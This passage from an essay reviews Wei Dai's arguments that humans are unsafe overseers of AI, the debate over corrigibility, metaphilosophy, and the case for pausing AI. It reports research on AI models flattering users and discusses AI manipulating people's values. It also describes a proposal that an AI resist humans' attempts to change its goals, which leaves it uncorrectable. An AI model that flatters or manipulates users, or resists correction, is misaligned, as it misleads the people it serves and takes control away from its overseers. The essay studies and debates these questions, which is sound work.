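Accidental corruption looks more like sycophancy, AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers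 more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on user ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to.

Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions soon after the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about lasting changes in character. To study value corruption, researchers would have to follow people for years and determine which changes those people would reject after good reflection. There is no agreed method for determining that.

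### How far human judgment extends

Dai used to think that humans probably had something like software bugs, which made them behave badly only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning convinced him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

If so, corrigible AI, one of the five routes, has a serious weakness. An AI that accepts correction from its users will also accept it from users whose values have been corrupted, so Dai says corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

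Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But humans can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should help them detect bad inputs. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas machine learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data.

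Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning. If a grand theory of society says that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the commenter argued, the gut feeling that this is wrong guards against acting on the theory. Dai replied with a case where instinct gives little guidance. Someone playing a computer game discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are running on another computer? Leaving the game on could also be wrong, since it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

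Dai came to think that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories may be cases of humans already exploiting these weaknesses, and he expected a powerful AI to exploit them more effectively. Shah agreed on balance that some arguments probably work like adversarial examples on explicit reasoning, but still thought the case was less clear than for machine learning.

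Humans went from small foraging groups to running modern states without their judgment becoming random, which counts against the idea that it works only in a very narrow range of situations. But they usually had generations to adapt to each change, and much of the adapting happened through disasters.

Paul Christiano, whose approach to AI alignment Dai often discussed, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating correctly. He doubted that the analogy between humans and machine learning systems added much, because the solutions available for each look quite different. Dai thought the analogy gave a reason to distrust humans much more.

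They also disagreed about priorities. Commenting on a draft of Dai's post, Christiano put the chance of AI becoming solidly superhuman within 20 years at over a third, and guessed that alignment failures would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. Multiplying the two and dividing by 20 years gives a loss of about 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. He supported other people doing the work on values, but thought he should stay with alignment, where he had built up knowledge that was hard to pass on. He said the disagreement was about numbers rather than principle, and that a rough calculation for harmful changes in values would be useful.

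### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

The commenter who had asked about aligned superintelligence also raised a more basic objection. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a panda a gibbon, because the animal is in fact a panda. But if a person's values are the standard, what could they be wrong about? The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random.

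Dai had no definitive answer, but argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that people learned in childhood, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Values extended at random to unfamiliar situations seem more like that preference. Philosophy might show whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values, or whether there is an objective morality to consult.

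Dai partly accepted the point about indifference. People's values apply to their mental models of the world, so if a situation is too alien for them to model, they can't evaluate it. But this creates another weakness, because an AI could deceive the part of the mind that builds the models. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities already mislead people in a similar way about how much good their donations do. A donor who wants to help children and gives to a useless charity has made a mistake by their own standard, whatever the truth about morality. Many cases of manipulation may be like this, although a sudden change in what someone ultimately wants is harder to call a mistake.

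### Deferring to idealised humans

*Three AI Safety Related Ideas* argues that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. It also proposes a hybrid approach, in which the AI's ultimate aim would be to do what idealised humans would want after full reflection. These humans could be detailed computer emulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody can manipulate them.

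Running such emulations would take too much computing power at first, so the designers would also give the AI a hint that it can learn about the idealised humans by studying real ones. If the real humans later became corrupted, the AI might be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want. Dai adds that the AI should resist real humans' attempts to change its ultimate goal, since they might all become corrupted in the same direction without the AI noticing. This safeguard also means that nobody can correct the AI if the designers describe the idealised humans badly.

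Shah said he would often trust real people with something at stake over idealised people reasoning about their situation from far away. Christiano answered that idealised humans could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment. Shah accepted most of this but suspected that they would avoid some important experiences, such as waterboarding, even when they needed to understand them. Christiano also said that the emulations might behave differently once they realised they were probably in a simulation, and that they might look after themselves instead of the people they were modelled on.

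Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AI not to have human safety problems, which would make the technical work much easier. Dai asked how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation by an AI. Christiano pointed out that people have two roles in his approach. Some train the AI to be helpful and corrigible, and careful selection and training could make them safer. Others are the ordinary users the AI serves, and trained supervisors cannot replace them. For users, he suggested research on what corrupts values, AIs better at helping people clarify what they want, and safer default settings on technologies that might manipulate them.

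### Eight human flaws

By 2026 Dai's case against human overseers no longer rested mainly on the comparison with machine learning. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, from July of that year, lists eight flaws that Dai expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced human intelligence:

1. Humans have no workable moral framework, since all the main ethical theories have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
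3. They don't realise how bad they are at either.
4. Human morality is in practice a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
5. People want power and status, which not everyone can have, but those who plan for the long-term future hardly ever discuss this motive.
6. People are easy to manipulate through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality and plausible philosophical arguments.
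7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws.
8. They underestimate how flawed they are and how the problems connect, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

One commenter rejected much of the list. In the commenter's view, morality began as rules that helped groups survive. Ethical theories are rough summaries of those rules and were never attempts to describe a moral truth, so it is no surprise that they all have problems. Humanity would then need to answer far fewer questions before doing anything irreversible. The commenter also defended pursuing status, because it motivates people to get things done, and deferring to institutions, because it helps hold society together.

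Dai's evidence for the third flaw includes the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder wanted to do as much good as possible, and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to build Friendly AI itself. The same commenter thought that FTX was more an example of fraud and bad incentives than of philosophical overconfidence, and that some people are much more competent than others. This criticism is fair, since two organisations are weak evidence about a whole species. The sixth flaw has better support, including the persuasion experiments and a long history of cults.

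The philosopher Toby Ord was very sympathetic to Dai's position but wasn't sure how to make the statement "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful. There is no other species to compare humans with. Dai's argument may need only a weaker claim, that humans are not good enough at philosophy for the decisions that powerful AI will force on them.

In a separate LessWrong note, Dai also accused professional philosophers of overconfidence. Dai wrote that they propose new solutions to ancient questions with great confidence, rarely attack their own ideas at length, and rarely say that confusion is the right response to a problem, except sometimes in ethics. Dai added that few seem worried that philosophical difficulty could make AI alignment fail, and suggested that people who find philosophy very hard may avoid the profession and that academia does little to reward those who admit confusion.

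Two academic philosophers disagreed with parts of this. One said that the confident tone of many papers is a stylistic convention and does not show how sure their authors are. The other said that philosophers often abandon projects as problems accumulate but seldom say so in print, because few people want to read a paper that only retracts an earlier one. Some have publicly changed their views, including Hilary Putnam, who was famous for doing so on scientific realism, and Wesley Salmon, who gave up an influential theory of causal explanation after Philip Kitcher produced counterexamples. Another commenter quoted David Chalmers, who gave 10% credence to the view that consciousness is an illusion, 30% each to panpsychism and dualism, and the rest to something else.

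When Dai asked whether they knew of anyone who had moved into metaphilosophy because their original problems proved too hard, neither could name a clear case. One said that philosophers often move from ethics to metaethics for that reason. The other said that many become more interested in the methods of their own field as they gain experience. Dai wanted philosophers to go further and study philosophical reasoning as a whole.

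## Whether philosophy can keep pace, and the case for slowing AI

If people can trust neither AI nor their own judgment on hard philosophical questions, they need time to get better at answering them. Dai's fourth premise is that AI will leave them less time, because by default it speeds up technology more than philosophy. It is easy to run together three different claims here:

- Technology advances faster than philosophy.
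- AI makes the gap grow faster than it would have grown anyway.
- People must finish enough philosophy before they make irreversible choices.

Few people dispute that technology advances faster than philosophy, but this has been true for centuries and is not by itself a reason to slow AI. The case for slowing AI depends most on the claim about irreversible choices, because a late answer to a philosophical question does much less harm if people can still act on it.

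A toy example with invented numbers shows how the gap arises. Suppose a question needs 100 years of philosophy at the speed humans work now, and technology is measured in years of progress at today's speed.

| | Technology speed | Philosophy speed | Time to answer | Technology that arrives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1× | 1× | 100 years | 100 years' worth |
| Uneven speed-up | 10× | 2× | 50 years | 500 years' worth |
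| Even speed-up | 10× | 10× | 10 years | 100 years' worth |

The last column is 100 × (technology speed ÷ philosophy speed), so an even speed-up changes only the date. If 200 years' worth of technology will force an irreversible choice, such as what kinds of minds to create on other planets, people have their answer in time both without AI and with the even speed-up. With the uneven speed-up, the choice comes after 20 years, when they have done only 40 of the 100 years' worth of philosophical work, so slowing AI would help. But if the choice comes after 50 years' worth of technology, they are too late in every case, and slowing AI only postpones the mistake.

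The exception is when building powerful AI is itself the irreversible step. A pause then postpones the deadline while philosophical work continues, whether or not AI widens the gap. Dai thinks building superintelligence is such a step, so his case could hold without the fourth premise, though it is stronger with it.

### The exchange with Shah about rates

In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Rohin Shah asked Dai for arguments that AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress. Shah had probably believed this in the past, but now suspected he had confused it with the weaker claim that technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy. Humans are good at technology and bad at philosophy, and he expected AI to be similar. He thought the gap might even shrink, because other animals can manage a little technology but no philosophy, which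 suggests that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve on them there. Shah described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Shah also saw no reason why a corrigible AI couldn't help with metaphilosophy. Dai had argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't be much help. Shah answered that if the problem is simply too hard for AI, starting now doesn't change that. If people have neglected the problem, they can tell the AI that they care about it but had more urgent things to do.

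Dai gave two reasons to expect philosophy to fall further behind AI capability. First, the obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is to train a system on how humans argue, which he considered riskier than leaving the work to humans. Unless somebody finds a better method, people must either take that risk or let the gap widen. Second, companies may spend more on improving AI's technical ability than its philosophical ability because there is more demand for technical ability.

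Neither reason convinced Shah, who argued that technology is hard to automate too, since real-world experiments yield little data, while a lot of philosophy is easy to find online. He added that the economy already spends far more on technology than on philosophy, so companies that do the same with AI would only continue the status quo. That seems right, because unequal spending widens the gap only if AI makes the spending more unequal or makes the same inequality matter more.

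Dai replied that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones, and that researchers can find their mistakes through experiments. He concluded that developers can push AI much harder in technology. Shah accepted this for AI that works on technology directly, but he thought developers would have to use indirect methods that rely on human reasoning because they lacked data. In that case, he argued, Dai's point would be a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but not evidence that technology gains more from AI. Dai then asked how anyone would know whether an apparently helpful AI was improving philosophy or leading it astray, and Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position.

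Shah and Dai never agreed on the rates. Shah stayed optimistic but took the optimism out of his newsletter because he had no good argument for it. His best argument was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had put people into situations they handled badly, but he pointed out that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would think so too. He also suggested that the problem comes mainly from humans' poor judgment in unfamiliar situations, and that AI makes it more urgent. Dai thought this made sense. He thought philosophy would have a better chance of keeping up without AI, but he would still be quite concerned.

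Paul Christiano asked Dai whether technology outpacing philosophy is a problem of its own, which people can assess separately from other AI risks. Christiano thought that metaphilosophy and the control of AI should be separate projects. He also guessed, less firmly, that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next century's worth of thinking, and that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would help. This division makes sense because someone can work on control without a theory of philosophy. But both projects have the same deadline, and building more capable AI sooner leaves less time for each.

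### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI speeding up an intellectual field. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and it learned from the proofs that passed. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, and by 2026 AI was solving open research problems.

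This fits Dai's expectation that AI will help soonest where people know how to recognise a correct answer. A computer can find a gap in a formal proof almost at once, but people may never discover a mistake about which minds matter morally. These results in mathematics don't measure the speed of progress in philosophy, or even in most technology, since a new drug still needs trials that take years. AI has become steadily better at judging philosophical arguments, but nobody has counted the philosophical problems it has resolved, and philosophers might not agree on a count.

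Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding but more than science and technology. Unlike science, philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments. Dai has also called it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy much more than science and technology, though he wasn't sure what would follow. If AI does have that effect, the fourth premise is false as stated.

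Dai can reply that more philosophy doesn't help if much of it is persuasive but wrong. Davidson agreed that an AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all, though he thought existing systems were pretty good at it. So the fourth premise depends heavily on the second, that nobody knows how to make AI philosophy reliable, and faster progress in mathematics can't settle whether the second is true.

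### From difficulty to delay

In a 2019 comment on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai saw only a small chance that anyone would solve metaphilosophy before advanced AI arrives, but he thought someone should try, because success would be very valuable and failure would at least provide evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept major sacrifices such as stopping technological progress, though he didn't expect the evidence to be very persuasive. So far there is little such evidence, because hardly anyone has tried to solve the problem.

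More recently Dai has suggested, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, that a solution may take at least several decades, and that people may need a solution to defend themselves against manipulation by AI. Philosophers have worked on both subjects for much longer than that and still disagree, so the comparison suggests that a solution could take much longer than several decades. One commenter added that people have struggled for centuries with some of the other problems AI raises, so a pause of about a decade may not solve those either.

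How much a pause helps depends partly on how many problems people have to solve. Dai illustrates this with a function:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

Here x is the length of the pause in years and f(x) is the chance of solving one problem in time. That chance is 50% with no pause, 75% with ten years and 87.5% with twenty, so each decade adds half as much as the one before. If a good future requires solving four such problems, and the chances are independent, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴. That is about 6% with no pause, 32% with ten years, 59% with twenty and 77% with thirty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone who thinks many things have to go right will want a long pause.

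OpenAI spent six months making its language model GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. A thirty-year pause would be 60 times as long.

Dai also worries that ordinary safety work may shorten the time available. In 2025 he distinguished legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers understand, from illegible ones, which they don't recognise or understand and so don't delay deployment over. Suppose a company knows that its model helps people make weapons but has never considered whether it corrupts users' values. It withholds the model until researchers fix the weapons problem, then releases it with the other problem unsolved. The researchers' fix has brought the release forward. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can have low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

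Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for solutions even to problems they understand. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore legible problems, then solving one doesn't hasten deployment and explaining another to them won't delay it, which weakens both halves of Dai's argument. Dai mentions a different objection, which he attributes to Christiano, that work on today's models may build the knowledge researchers need for less legible problems later.

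### The long reflection and the Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), Dai objects that the idea of an AI pause leaves open how long the pause should last and what it is for. The usual purpose given is to make AI safer, but Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe either. The long reflection does have a purpose, but Dai thinks its name suggests that humans mainly need more time to think. He proposes that humanity instead spend a long period repairing its own flaws, including poor strategy and a weakness for flattery, before it builds superintelligence.

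Dai doesn't promise that this will work. His main hope rests on the fact that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and may continue to if nobody gets the power to permanently stop it. One commenter explained the progress by saying that machines and wealth made decency easier, so that a rich person today has no need of slaves, and that public scrutiny made it more rewarding. If that is right, stopping technology could also stop some of the moral progress that Dai wants to protect.

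Toby Ord, who set out the long reflection in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, endorsed both ideas and called them "parts of the same thing". He thought Dai's list described abilities people would have to improve during the reflection. They would also need scientific knowledge about what is achievable and what each route would require. Dai's 2019 list of routes placed the reflection after the arrival of AI, but Ord said he had imagined it happening before superintelligence.

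Ord proposes that people postpone radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until they are sure the risk is low or unavoidable. Meanwhile they could still develop narrower and safer tools, such as software that proves theorems. He thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and has calculated an upper limit of millions of years before the delay would lose an appreciable fraction of the future.

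Ord and Dai disagree about whether security from other risks comes first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences before turning to reflection. Dai believes humanity can become secure only once the self-correction is largely finished. Even with every outside danger gone, people might lock in a wrong answer or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord accepts that such traps may exist, but he expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, as they have for the last three thousand years without a formal plan.

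Ord's order seems right for dangers that could kill everyone, because nobody can correct anything after extinction. His confidence about slow traps is less convincing if AI can change people's values quickly. The two periods can also overlap, and Ord calls the strict sequence a simplification.

### When to pause, and when to stop pausing

Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help with the problems, and that people will accept only a limited amount of pausing. He also thinks a pause soon after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. In the toy example, a ten-year pause is enough for a tenth of the work at today's speed, and for all of it if AI has made philosophy ten times faster. William MacAskill also prefers to wait until after human-level AI to pause. This surprised Dai,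 since MacAskill still thinks humanity will probably miss most of the future's potential value, although he has raised his estimate of the future's expected value from under 1% of that potential to between 5% and 10%.

Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early one could set a precedent, and people could use it to make AI better at philosophy before making it more capable. Otherwise the AI available during a later pause may be excellent at coding and persuasion but little help with philosophy. A later pause may also be harder to get, because more capable AI will earn more money. Davidson granted that one pause could make another more likely, but thought it could also put people off if nothing useful came of it. He leaned towards slowing down instead of stopping, so that developers could work on problems as they arose.

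A philosopher who works on AI safety suggested that a corrigible assistant with no philosophical agenda of its own could set out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Dai answered that this tree of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arguments. Someone has to choose which branches to explore, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Many people would be tempted to let the AI decide. If there is no pause in AI development, Dai now thinks good strategic advice from AI may matter even more than its philosophical competence.

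Another LessWrong commenter feared that Dai had set an impossible goal for metaphilosophy and would use the lack of a solution to justify a costly pause. The commenter thought philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80 or 90% of the future's value far more easily than all of it. Someone else replied that narrowing the question too early would lead people back to the strategies they were trying to replace. The first commenter's worry is a good objection to a pause that lasts until someone solves metaphilosophy. But Dai has also suggested that a first pause could have the nearer goal of aligned AI that is competent at philosophy and strategy. That goal is still ambitious, but developers could test for parts of it.

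A good future may also need less agreement than Dai assumes. In his June 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai also discussed whether people must converge on philosophical answers or whether well-designed institutions are enough. In his forum comments he doubts that institutions can make the better arguments win, because people disagree about which arguments are better and most are poorly equipped to reflect on their values. He thinks a solution requires at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it. That is a very high standard, given that courts and elections already let people who disagree live together. But they work partly because a later court or parliament can reverse a decision, and irreversible choices lack that safeguard.

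A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that the real bottleneck is coordination. The commenter cited climate change as evidence that humans handle large, long-term problems badly, and said that unless they improve, they can neither contain AI nor carry out a self-correction. Dai mentions this weakness but leaves it off his list of flaws that may remain even with AI's help. The commenter is right that agreement has to come early, because if only one company or country pauses, its rivals can carry on. But even with the political will to pause, people would still need to work out what to do during the pause and when to end it.

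One reader asked how anyone will know when humans are safe, and suspected that the answer was "never", which would make the proposal unworkable. Another suggested building a mathematical model of the tensions between technology, politics and culture, and testing it against history. If people assess one radical step at a time, as Ord suggests, they don't need a general test of human safety.

Another commenter would drop the goal of improving humans and only make sure mistakes stay small and slow enough to correct. This would require much less of people, but they would still have to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, and they might not recognise a gradual change in their own values as irreversible.
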